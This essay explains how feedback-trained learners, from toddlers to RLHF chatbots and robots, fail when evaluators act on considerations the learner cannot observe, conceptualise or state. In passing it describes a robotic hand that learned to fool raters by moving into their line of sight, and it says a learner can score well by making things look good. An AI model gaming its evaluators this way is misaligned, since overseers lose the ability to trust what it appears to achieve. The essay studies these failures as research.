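# Learning values from feedback when the relevant considerations are inaccessible to the learner

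## The problem and four kinds of inaccessibility

People and machines both learn how to behave from other people's feedback. A parent praises or scolds a child, a teacher corrects an essay, and a company pays raters to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The *learner* is the person or machine whose behaviour the feedback changes. The *evaluator* is whoever gives the feedback, by rating, comparing, correcting or demonstrating. Evaluators usually base their verdicts on *considerations*, which are facts that count for or against an action, such as that a food is slowly poisonous. A problem arises when the evaluator acts on a consideration that the learner can't access. The learner then receives a *training signal* (a score, a preferred answer, an action to copy) without the fact behind it.

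Young children spend much of their second year in this position. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, filmed 26 infants at home at 14, 19 and 24 months and recorded 1,861 occasions, about ten an hour, on which a mother tried to stop her child or found fault with what the child was doing. The mothers gave a reason ("That'll hurt your sister") on 41 percent of these occasions, so most of the time the child got a "no" or a hand on the arm without an explanation. The children probably didn't understand many of the explanations they did get. Dahl cites earlier work in which infants early in their second year understood only 30 to 40 percent of requests for objects.

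A child who touches a hot heater finds out directly why not to, but a child who hits its sister feels no pain and so, as Dahl points out, depends on other people's reactions to learn that anything is wrong. Children do learn something from these reactions, since by about three they judge that harming others is wrong, but how they learn it is disputed. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* explains early compliance by very general processes, in which the child learns to group various movements together as what an adult would call "giving" and repeats what has earned a hug or a smile.

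Roughly the same account applies to a chatbot. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer other content. Training on their ratings makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who needed to hear about it. The paper calls income in this example *hidden context*, meaning a fact that influences the evaluator's judgement but is absent from the data the learner receives.

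### How feedback becomes behaviour

The standard method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three stages, starting from a language model that has already learned to predict text.

In the first stage of training, people write good answers as demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them. The result is a *policy*, the learner's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. It is written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If training stops here, the system has only copied a policy.

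Next come comparisons, because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one real example from the survey, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that it's good to check. The user prefers the second answer. Engineers then fit a *reward model* $r(x, y)$, which gives every answer a score, to many such choices, so that the scores reproduce the choices as well as possible under this assumption:

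$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

People are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, but if one scores 1 point higher, they choose it about 73 percent of the time. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

The last stage is optimisation. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to maximise

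$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

which is the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the policy that the demonstrations produced ($\tau$ sets how heavy the penalty is). The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that pursues the score without restraint may end up exploiting its flaws. There are also shortcuts. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a family of methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy on the comparisons directly. For present purposes the difference is small, since the comparisons carry the human judgement in both.

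The person who preferred the Ramaphosa answer may have done so because it was correct, because of the caveat, or because it was longer. The comparison records the preference but not the reason for it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If they are right, a preference label is the result of reasoning that the data leave out.

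The Pell Grant case illustrates this numerically. Suppose that 80 percent of users have high incomes (the share that Siththaranjan and colleagues use as an illustration) and all prefer the other content, while every low-income user prefers the grant information. The comparisons then split 80 to 20, and the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, in favour of the other content. This mild preference reflects the mix of users and isn't held by any of them, but the optimisation stage applies it to everyone, including the student who can't pay for college. A million more comparisons from the same mix would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise. Imitation has a similar problem, called *policy averaging*, in which the copied policy is the average of the teacher's actions over everything the learner can't tell apart.

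### Four ways to be out of reach

A consideration can be inaccessible to the learner in four quite different ways, and the remedies differ too.

The learner may *not observe* a relevant consideration. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention a case where raters' preferences depend on the day of the week but the fitted model ignores the date. The date is an ordinary fact that the model could use if it were added to the input.

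The learner may have *no concept* for a relevant consideration. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that treats a person's push as a correction. The robot scores its movements by a weighted list of features, which includes distance to the table but not distance to the person's body. When the person pushes the arm away from their body, the robot can only change the weights of the features it has, so it learns to move closer to the table. Someone, or some learning process, has to add the missing feature, and better sensors wouldn't help.

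Or the learner may *not yet have experienced* the relevant consideration, and may never do so. A toddler whose mother insists on a sun hat will experience the harm it prevents only years later, or never if the hat stays on. Dahl's coders gave such hazards, where harm is detectable only with repeated exposure, the lowest of five grades of seriousness because the scale measured immediate consequences. In Dahl's data, the firmness of the feedback doesn't make up for the missing experience. Mothers were more insistent about harm that children did to others than about dangers that children ran themselves, although the dangers to the children were more serious on average (2.94 on the scale, compared with 2.05). A child who read firmness as a measure of physical danger would therefore rank the two in the wrong order. The firmness may well carry some other information, for instance that hitting is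 *wrong* in a way that climbing on the couch isn't, but the child has to work out what that information is.

Finally, the learner may be *unable to state* the consideration. A one-year-old can sort various movements into giving and not giving, and hand over a toy at the right moment, long before it can say what giving is or why people like it. This case differs from the others because the learner may already be acting well.

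### Who has access

All of this concerns the learner's side. Evaluators have blind spots as well, and the combination matters.

| | Learner has access | Learner lacks access |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator has access | The feedback can reward acting on the consideration, but other facts may fit the same feedback, and the learner may pick up one of those. | The feedback depends on something the learner can't use. Training produces an average, or ties the behaviour to a stand-in. |
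| Evaluator lacks access | The feedback follows how things look to the evaluator. A learner that knows better can score well by making things look good. | Nobody's judgement carries the consideration. Behaviour can fit it only by luck, or once the consequences surface and change the feedback. |

The child who hits and the admissions assistant both belong in the top-right cell. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) formalizes this case. Each round has a hidden state, such as what the human wants at that moment, which only the human observes. The human acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. The two share an objective, so they do well if the human's actions come to signal the state. This is a favorable case, since the human is there to signal in every round. A student who mentions that money is tight gives the admissions assistant such a signal, but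 one who doesn't mention it gets the answer that suits the average customer.

Evaluators may see too little to judge behavior correctly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand trained to grasp an object by human raters who saw only flat renderings of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight, where it looked as if it was going for the object. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists two other kinds of inaccessibility. A person may see everything but lack the competence to judge it, as with a long mathematical proof, or may judge every feature correctly but be unable to put a number on how much each one matters to them.

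Paul Christiano's 2020 term "inaccessible information" belongs in this bottom-left cell. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used it for information that a trained model may have but its *trainers* can't check or extract. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem with a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions very well. But the training checked only positions, so they have no direct way to extract whatever the network has learned about why planets move as they do. Inaccessible information is easy to confuse with an inaccessible consideration, which is one that the *learner* can't observe, has no concept for, hasn't experienced or can't state, however obvious it may be to the evaluator.

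### Tracking and proxies

When training seems to have worked and the learner does what the evaluator wanted, its behaviour may track the relevant consideration or depend on a proxy for it. Behaviour *tracks* a consideration when it would change if the consideration changed, including outside the training cases. A *proxy* is something the learner can detect that goes along with the consideration in the training cases.

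The robot arm illustrates the difference. The woman's push moved the arm away from her body and also happened to move it nearer to the table. The robot could detect nearness to the table, so that became the proxy. If she sits right beside the table the next day, her wish will be the same, but an arm that has learned to stay low over the table will carry its cup straight past her. This kind of mistake can happen without an unlucky push. When Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a robot arm as it carried a cup, even pushes aimed at a feature the robot didn't know about changed the known features by a non-negligible amount.

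To tell whether a model has learned a consideration or a proxy for it, one has to break the link between them and see which one the model's behaviour follows. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) does this with a dataset whose raters judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so that the type of prompt indicates which objective the raters used. The paper varies how closely prompt type matches objective, from perfectly to randomly, and evaluates the reward models both on cases that fit the usual pairing and on cases that violate it. A reward model that relies on prompt type would pass on the former and fail on the latter. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests individual answers. A language model edits one property of an answer, for example by making it stronger, with instructions to leave everything else alone, including any mistakes. If the reward model's score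 changes, the property, or something very close to it, affects the score.

Developmental psychologists face a version of this problem. In *Maternal Psychological Problems During Pregnancy and Child Externalizing Problems*, a parent forbids a three-year-old to touch some attractive toys. The coders record "committed compliance" if the child embraces the rule and needs no prompting, and "situational compliance" if the child needs regular reminders. Reminders are a proxy that disappears when the parent leaves the room, so a stricter test would be to leave the child alone with the toys. Passing that test would show that the behaviour doesn't depend on reminders, but not that it depends on whatever made the rule a good one, because a child who would obey a pointless rule just as faithfully would also pass.

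A policy takes what the learner observes and returns an action (or probabilities of actions), so if two situations look exactly alike to the learner, it will treat them alike, whatever the evaluator wanted. Its behaviour can therefore track an unobserved fact only through a proxy, something observable that changes when the fact does. A child who has learned to refuse bitter berries avoids poisonous berries that taste bitter but eats poisonous ones that taste sweet. Some proxies are reliable across a much wider range of cases than others, so it matters a good deal which one the training happens to select.

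This leaves two questions. The first is whether training can make behaviour track considerations the learner can't access, and how far beyond the training cases the tracking extends. The second is whether a learner whose behaviour does track them is acting for those reasons itself. A child may refrain from hitting for years before it can explain what is wrong with hitting. We could say that the child was acting on the other child's pain all along, or that only its parents were, and they passed on the habit. Philosophers discuss this as *responsiveness to reasons*, which means being moved to act by the facts that make the action right, whether or not one believes or can say that those facts make it right.

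## When the teacher knows something the learner cannot see

Of the four kinds of inaccessibility, a fact that the learner doesn't observe is the easiest to analyse, because the limit on what training can achieve is a theorem. Let $Z$ be the hidden fact, $X$ what the learner observes, and $A$ the action it takes. For a child picking berries, $Z$ might be whether a berry is poisonous, $X$ its taste, and $A$ eating it or spitting it out. If the action depends on the hidden fact only through the observation, then

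$$I(A;Z) \le I(X;Z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit if the first reveals how a fair coin landed. To prove the inequality, split the information that $X$ and $A$ jointly carry about $Z$ in two ways:

$$I(X,A;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(A;Z \mid X) = I(A;Z) + I(X;Z \mid A)$$

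The term $I(A;Z \mid X)$ measures what the action reveals about the hidden fact to someone who already knows the observation. It is zero because the learner had only the observation to act on. The last term can't be negative, so $I(A;Z)$ can't exceed $I(X;Z)$. If taste is unrelated to whether a berry is poisonous, no amount of scolding or praise can make the child eat poisonous berries less often than harmless ones.

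What training can teach is the action that is best on average given the observation:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,Z) \mid X = x\big]$$

where $u(a,Z)$ is how good action $a$ is when the hidden fact is $Z$. If one sweet berry in ten is deadly, a well-trained child leaves all the sweet ones alone. That is the right policy for someone who has only taste to go on, and it's the wrong choice for nine berries out of ten.

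The limit applies only to facts that vary from case to case. If a family sends back every dish with peanuts because the daughter is allergic, their cook will stop using peanuts, even if no one mentions the allergy. The cook can learn this habit from feedback because the allergy is the same every evening. In a restaurant where allergies differ from table to table and the cook isn't told about them, the same kind of feedback can only make the cook more or less careful with everyone.

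### What copying produces

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the version with four doors, door 1 gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that stays the same every round. Of the other three doors, one gives a reward of 2 and two give a penalty of 2, and the good door changes at random each round. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it immediately. The learner sees four closed doors and cannot tell which one is good.

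Over many rounds the teacher opens doors 2, 3 and 4 a third of the time each and never touches door 1. A learner that copies the teacher ends up with the same frequencies but without the knowledge behind them, and earns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2 - 2 - 2) = -\tfrac{2}{3}$$

per round on average. The teacher earns 2, and anyone who simply enters the code at door 1 earns 1. The learner has a flawless teacher and copies it as closely as it can, and it would still have done better to walk up to the dull door.

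The general result is policy averaging. Write $S$ for the full situation and $f(S)$ for the part of it that the learner observes. Then the policy that imitation produces is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

The average runs over all the situations that look like $o$, weighted by how often each one comes up in training. The learner arrives at this average because imitation training penalises it by the cross-entropy between the teacher's action probabilities and its own. It has to use the same probabilities in all situations that look alike, and the teacher's average gives the lowest total penalty. The result assumes that the learner can represent any policy based on its observations. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between teacher and learner the *imitation gap*.

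Copying also fails to teach a learner to look around, because a teacher who already knows the answer never does. Another of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The learner starts in the middle and can see only one step ahead, so it should pick a direction, walk until it sees that end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the teacher went left half the time and right half the time, so a learner that copies it in effect flips a coin at every step until it sees an end. If each end is ten steps from the middle, the learner takes 19 steps on average to reach the goal by searching sensibly and 91 by copying.

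One of their experiments has the same structure. The learner has to cross a grid with rivers of lava, and in one version the grid is dark until the learner uses a light switch. The teacher has a map and never touches the switch. Pure imitation scored 0.88 out of 1 on the lit grid and 0 on the dark one.

A learner that relies on the rewards it receives instead of the teacher's choices can in principle avoid the trap in Poisoned Doors. It tries the doors, finds that doors 2, 3 and 4 lose money on average, and settles on door 1. Even a hint about the prize may not change this. If a light over one of the risky doors is right 70 percent of the time, following it pays $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$ on average, which is less than the 1 behind door 1. Following the light is better than choosing door 1 only if the light is right more than 75 percent of the time.

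In practice the code is an obstacle, because in the experiment it had ten symbols with three possibilities each (59,049 codes), and a wrong code earned no reward. Learning from rewards alone scored 0, so the learner avoided the poisoned doors but evidently never learned the code. Imitation scored −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. The common approach of imitating first and then learning from rewards did little better than imitation (−0.17 for the best variants), because the learner started the second stage with a habit of never trying door 1.

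Weihs and colleagues' own method scored 1. It trains the learner on a mixture of imitation and reward, and sets the mixture separately for each situation:

$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on imitation, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as the distance $d$ grows. This distance is between the teacher's action and what a second learner that only imitates would do in the same situation. In front of the doors the imitator can only guess, so the distance is $\ln 3$, and with $\alpha = 4$ the weight on imitation drops to 1/81. Once the learner stands at the keypad of door 1, copying works again because the code, though hidden, never changes. The teacher can't pass on the location of the prize but can pass on the code, which is probably why the method succeeded where pure reward learning failed.

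The repair requires a reward that the learner can collect during training and a teacher whose actions can be compared with the learner's. It has been tested mostly in navigation. In one of two realistic simulations of homes, it reached the target in 88.2 percent of trials, against 79.0 percent for reward learning and 76.7 percent for imitation. In the other, reward learning did slightly better, with 31.6 percent against 29.9 percent for the repair. A company that trains a chatbot usually has no such independent reward and relies on people's judgements of the answers.

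### Actions, comparisons and scores

Judgements can take several forms, and with a hidden fact in play the form matters a great deal. Suppose that an option is worth 2 in 60 percent of cases and −200 in the other 40 percent, while the alternative is always worth 1. An evaluator who can see which case it is will prefer the gamble 60 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives the gamble the higher score, by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$ or about 0.41, and a policy that maximises the score always takes it. But its expected value is

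$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 200 = -78.8$$

Every one of the evaluator's answers was correct. The comparisons recorded which option was better in each case and left out by how much.

The table gives the average outcome in each example for a learner that has unlimited data but can't see the hidden fact. In the door example, the learner already has the code.

| What an informed evaluator supplies | Poisoned Doors | The gamble |
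|---|---|---|
| Actions to copy | Opens a risky door at random: −0.67 | Gambles 60 percent of the time: −46.9 |
| Comparisons | Opens door 1: 1 | Always gambles: −78.8 |
| Numerical scores, or realised rewards | Opens door 1: 1 | Takes the sure option: 1 |

Comparisons give the right answer for the doors because door 1 beats any given risky door two times out of three. In the gamble, they do worse than copying, since the copying learner at least takes the sure option 40 percent of the time. Numerical scores work in both examples. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to such scores by least squares recovers the expected value whatever the hidden context. But the evaluator then has to know and report how bad the bad case is.

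For comparisons they proved in 2023 that the fitted reward model ranks options by their *Borda count*. This is an old voting rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival below it on the list. In preference learning the hidden contexts are in effect the voters, and each one has as many votes as its share of the data:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

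where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that the evaluator prefers $a$ to $b$, averaged over the hidden context. The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally likely to come up.

With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, adding an option can reverse the order of the others. Suppose a third option, always worth 0, is added to the gamble and the sure option. The gamble beats each of the other two 60 percent of the time, so its average is 60 percent. The sure option wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the gamble and all of its comparisons with the new option, so its average is 70 percent and it now ranks first. How a reward model ranks two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw.

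Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the size of the loss disappears when the Borda count converts each value into a percentile among all the options in the same context, before averaging over contexts. The −200 counts as last place, just as −0.5 would. Preference learning therefore tends to give too little weight to people with a lot at stake, such as the student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant. The researchers point out that this isn't always a fault, because averaging the raw values could give control to whichever group has the most extreme preferences. Raters can also gain influence under the Borda count by misreporting what they prefer.

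The error can also go the other way. In one of their synthetic tests, options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its number. An option of 0.8 or more is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so its expected value is still its number. But 0.79 wins about 89 percent of its comparisons, while 0.9 wins only half. The fitted scores followed the Borda count, so they were too low for the options with the highest expected value.

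No method of fitting the comparisons can solve this in general. If the −200 in the two-option gamble is changed to 0, the informed evaluator makes exactly the same choices as before, but the gamble is now worth 1.2 on average and is the right one to take. Since the data are identical in the two cases, any method that gets one right gets the other wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which comparisons do recover the ranking by expected value, which is roughly that the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently. Passing moods might meet this condition, but income in the admissions example doesn't, because it greatly changes the value of one kind of answer and hardly affects the rest.

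Their repair, *distributional preference learning*, aims at detecting hidden context. The model gives each answer a range of scores in place of a single one. In one version it learns an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every answer, and fits them to the comparisons through

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Answers on which the judgements conflict get a wide spread, and more data of the same kind don't narrow it.

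They tried this on the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. Differences between the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness data and 77 percent with only the harmlessness data. When the two were mixed together and unlabelled, the figure fell to 53 percent, a correct sign that the inputs were missing something.

The team also used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. The distributional models did somewhat worse when judged by their average scores (30.5 and 32.1 percent). When the team scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its range, the rates fell to 20.3 and 13.4 percent, though accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower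 than the ordinary model's. The improvement therefore came from scoring answers cautiously, with the spread showing where caution was needed. The method assumes that the conflict shows up in the data and that the low end of the range reflects the harm. It can't recover magnitudes that the comparisons never contained. If raters only chose between an answer with the grant information and one without it, their choices wouldn't reveal how much each group had at stake.

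### When copying is good enough

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out which hidden facts do no harm to a learner that copies its teacher, a result that dates from 2020. Their example is a self-driving system that learns from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights. The human drivers see the tail light of the car in front and use it to decide whether to accelerate.

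In a toy version with only zeros and ones, the right action depends on the traffic and the tail light together. The driver always gets it right and earns a reward of 1. The tail light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the traffic looks like, so in the footage the driver appears to accelerate at random, half the time. A learner that reproduces this pattern perfectly will earn 0.5 on average, and no other policy based on the footage would earn more.

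Their criterion uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to each of its effects. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action, so that any remaining connection between action and outcome must come from somewhere else, such as a common cause. Then look for a set of facts, all visible to the learner, that makes action and outcome independent once their values are fixed:

$$(Y \perp X \mid \mathbf{Z}) \ \text{ in } \ \mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$$

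In the paper's notation, $X$ is the action, $Y$ is the outcome, $\mathbf{Z}$ is the set of visible facts, and $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$ is the diagram after the arrows are deleted. If such a set exists, a learner that copies the expert's action given those facts earns the same average reward as the expert, without ever seeing the reward. If no such set exists, the diagram and the demonstrations can't guarantee that the learner will match the expert, though the particular numbers in a dataset sometimes still make this possible.

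On the highway, the criterion fails because the tail light influences both the driver's action and the outcome, which makes it a *confounder*. Suppose instead that the driver speeds up whenever a favourite song comes on. The drone can't observe the song either, but the song has no effect on the road ahead. A learner that speeds up equally often at random does no worse on average than the driver. Policy averaging happens in both cases but worsens the results only in the first. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends ordinary copying whenever the criterion holds.

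Some confounders are hidden from the expert as well as the learner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes these from privileged information, which only the expert sees and which the learner may be able to infer in part from what happened earlier. A confounder that neither sees adds noise that the learner should try to remove from the demonstrations. Economists remove such noise with an *instrumental variable*, a quantity that affects what the expert responds to but is unconnected with the noise. Earlier work on imitation used the past state of the road as the instrument, assuming that a present disturbance can't have influenced it. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) points out that this assumption fails when a driver stays distracted through several traffic situations, because the distraction also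 shaped the earlier state. Its method allows disturbances of any length, provided that a valid instrument exists.

Observing more can even make a learner worse. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot's body is facing. The learner doesn't, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. In the wind conditions of the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so a learner that uses everything it observes comes to rely on it. When the wind changes, that learner steers the robot into walls. Tagor and colleagues extend Zhang and colleagues' criterion to long sequences of actions to calculate which observations are safe to use, and this excludes the compass.

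In the medium-sized maze, all four standard methods reached the goal in 0 percent of trials after the wind changed. The same methods without the compass reached it in 74 to 91 percent, compared with 88 percent for the expert. The versions with and without the compass had performed about equally well during training, so testing under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem.

The results are less clear for a humanoid robot in a large maze, where the expert succeeded only 7 percent of the time. Plain copying succeeded 5 percent of the time with the misleading sensor and 8 percent without it, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers built these environments so that the extra sensor would mislead, and they gave the method the causal diagram. Someone training a robot on real demonstrations would have to work out the diagram and assume, as the researchers do,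 that hidden disturbances affect only a short stretch of time.

### Finding out by acting

A learner that acts repeatedly while the hidden fact stays the same can gather evidence about it. The information limit still holds, but $X$ now includes everything the learner has seen so far, and $I(X;Z)$ can grow with every step. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is enough for the learner to eventually match the expert.

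The simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. Each pull is followed by a noisy "right" or "wrong" signal. After watching the expert, the learner has to play by itself.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 percent of the time and the signal is accurate 60 percent of the time. The learner first pulls lever 3 at random and receives the signal "wrong". By Bayes' rule, its confidence that lever 3 is correct should fall from 20 percent to 14 percent. But a learner trained only on recordings of the expert has learned that past pulls are strong evidence of the correct lever, because in the recordings they were. It treats its own random pull as if the expert had made it, so its confidence in lever 3 rises to 86 percent. Each further pull of lever 3 raises its confidence, even if it receives the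 signal "wrong" every time. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*, and engineers have seen it in self-driving systems that repeat their last steering or braking action.

The remedy is to let the learner act for itself during training, and either have an expert correct it in the situations it reaches or have it compare its results with the expert's in a simulator. Swamy and colleagues prove that such a learner eventually matches the expert's average reward under two main conditions. The learner must eventually be able to infer the hidden fact from the history, and it must be able to recover from its early mistakes. They prove no such guarantee for learners that train only on recordings, and they construct cases in which early errors keep such a learner permanently behind the expert.

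They also tested this on two simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert knew from the start. Giving the learner its last five steps of history made copying from recordings worse. When an expert corrected the learner's own attempts, the history did no harm, and in the long run it helped the learner predict the expert's actions. The guarantee doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' negative result, because the learner has no time to work out the state of a tail light that changes from moment to moment. The guarantee also doesn't help in Poisoned Doors, where the first door opened ends the round.

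If the good door stayed in place for several rounds, a learner could search for it. Suppose the learner knows the payoffs and the code, and initially assumes that each of the three risky doors is equally likely to be the good one. It opens them one at a time until it finds the prize, then keeps choosing that door. Over $n$ rounds this earns $2n - 4$ on average, compared with $n$ for always taking door 1, so searching is better on average if the prize stays put for more than four rounds. The calculation requires the payoffs and a reasonable prior, and the learner has to be able to survive two bad doors. A learner that has only demonstrations doesn't know the payoffs, so it can't tell whether searching is worthwhile. A chatbot is often better placed because it can ask a student about money, and one such question is only slightly annoying.

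### When people choose what they judge

If the chatbot asks and the student reveals the hidden fact, the system still has to have learned what follows from it, and the way companies collect preference data can prevent that. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* examines this problem in its experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models received the rater's objective as an input, so they had all the relevant information about the rater. But when the type of prompt matched the objective perfectly in the training data, all three designs scored just below 55 percent on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50. The training data had no examples of how someone who cares about helpfulness judges a dangerous request.

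In causal inference this is a failure of *overlap*. To learn what difference a fact makes, one needs cases where it varies while other things stay the same. Accuracy on the mismatched cases improved as the training data included more of them. Two design changes also helped. One made the model summarise the text before bringing in the objective. The other trained the summary so that a second network couldn't guess the objective from it, which removes traces of the type of prompt. Neither change fixed the failure when there was no overlap.

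Overlap is often poor because users write the prompts that they then judge. The paper gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon. Expertise influences both the question and the verdict, so it is a confounder in the same sense as the tail light. A reward model trained on such data may learn that niche medical questions call for jargon, and a worried patient who asks one then gets an answer meant for a doctor. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the confounding, but experts and patients would still disagree about the answers. Without information about who was judging, a reward model would again count votes.

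The experiment gave the models the rater's objective, which companies usually don't have. The paper leaves open the harder case, in which nobody has recorded the objective. It suggests inferring the objective from a user's background or earlier conversations, or asking users to explain their preferences.

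## When the learner has no concept for what matters

A learner has a *missing feature* when some property matters to the evaluator but appears in none of the learner's hypotheses. The learner can't even be uncertain about that property. It explains the feedback by the properties its hypotheses do include, and more feedback makes it more certain of the wrong explanation. This is worse than being unable to observe a fact, which a learner may still be able to allow for. A child who has learned that one sweet berry in ten is deadly can't tell whether the one in its hand is, but it knows the risk.

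Suppose that the robot arm with the cup has only two hypotheses about the woman who keeps pushing it. Either she wants the cup low over the table, in which case 90 percent of her pushes should go down, or she wants it high, in which case 10 percent should. What she really wants is for the arm to stay away from her body, and from where she sits that means pushing it down 60 percent of the time. After 20 pushes, 12 of them downward, the robot applies Bayes' rule. Each downward push multiplies the odds for "low" by 9 and each upward push divides them by 9, so if the odds started even they now stand at

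$$9^{12-8} = 6561$$

to 1. The robot is 99.98 percent sure of something false. After a hundred pushes in the same proportion, the odds would be about 12 billion billion to 1.

This is how Bayesian learning behaves in general when every hypothesis is wrong. If $p$ is the true pattern of feedback and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the patterns that two hypotheses predict, then after $n$ independent pieces of feedback

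$$\ln(\text{odds of 1 against 2}) \approx n\,\big[D(p\,\|\,q_2) - D(p\,\|\,q_1)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far a prediction lies from the truth. The odds grow exponentially in favour of whichever hypothesis is less wrong, however wrong that one is.

The "low" hypothesis predicted 18 downward pushes but only 12 came, which was a warning that it fit the data badly. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so a hypothesis that fits badly can still come out as the most probable if its rivals fit even worse. If the robot had also considered the hypothesis that the pushes had nothing to do with height, and so were equally likely to go up or down, it would have found the data 338 times as probable under that hypothesis as under "low".

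### What happens to the things left out

The damage grows when a system optimises for the value it has wrongly inferred. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and because $C$ also rises with every attribute, increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot increases its objective step by step, either to the maximum the constraint allows or indefinitely if there is no maximum.

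For example, suppose utility is $\ln a + \ln b$, with a fixed budget $a + b = 10$, and we reward the robot only for $a$.

| $a$ (rewarded) | $b$ (left out) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A robot that starts in the top row looks successful at first, because the person did need more of $a$. After the even split, each further increase in $a$ lowers utility, because the loss of $b$ outweighs the gain in $a$. The last step in the table raises $a$ by less than 1 percent and lowers utility by about 2.3. As $b$ approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

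Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in the general case, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its objective leaves out will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still lower that attribute to raise one that the objective includes. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually brings the person down to that level, provided that a left-out attribute can fall far enough and that the states which are both possible and at least that good form a *compact* set. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

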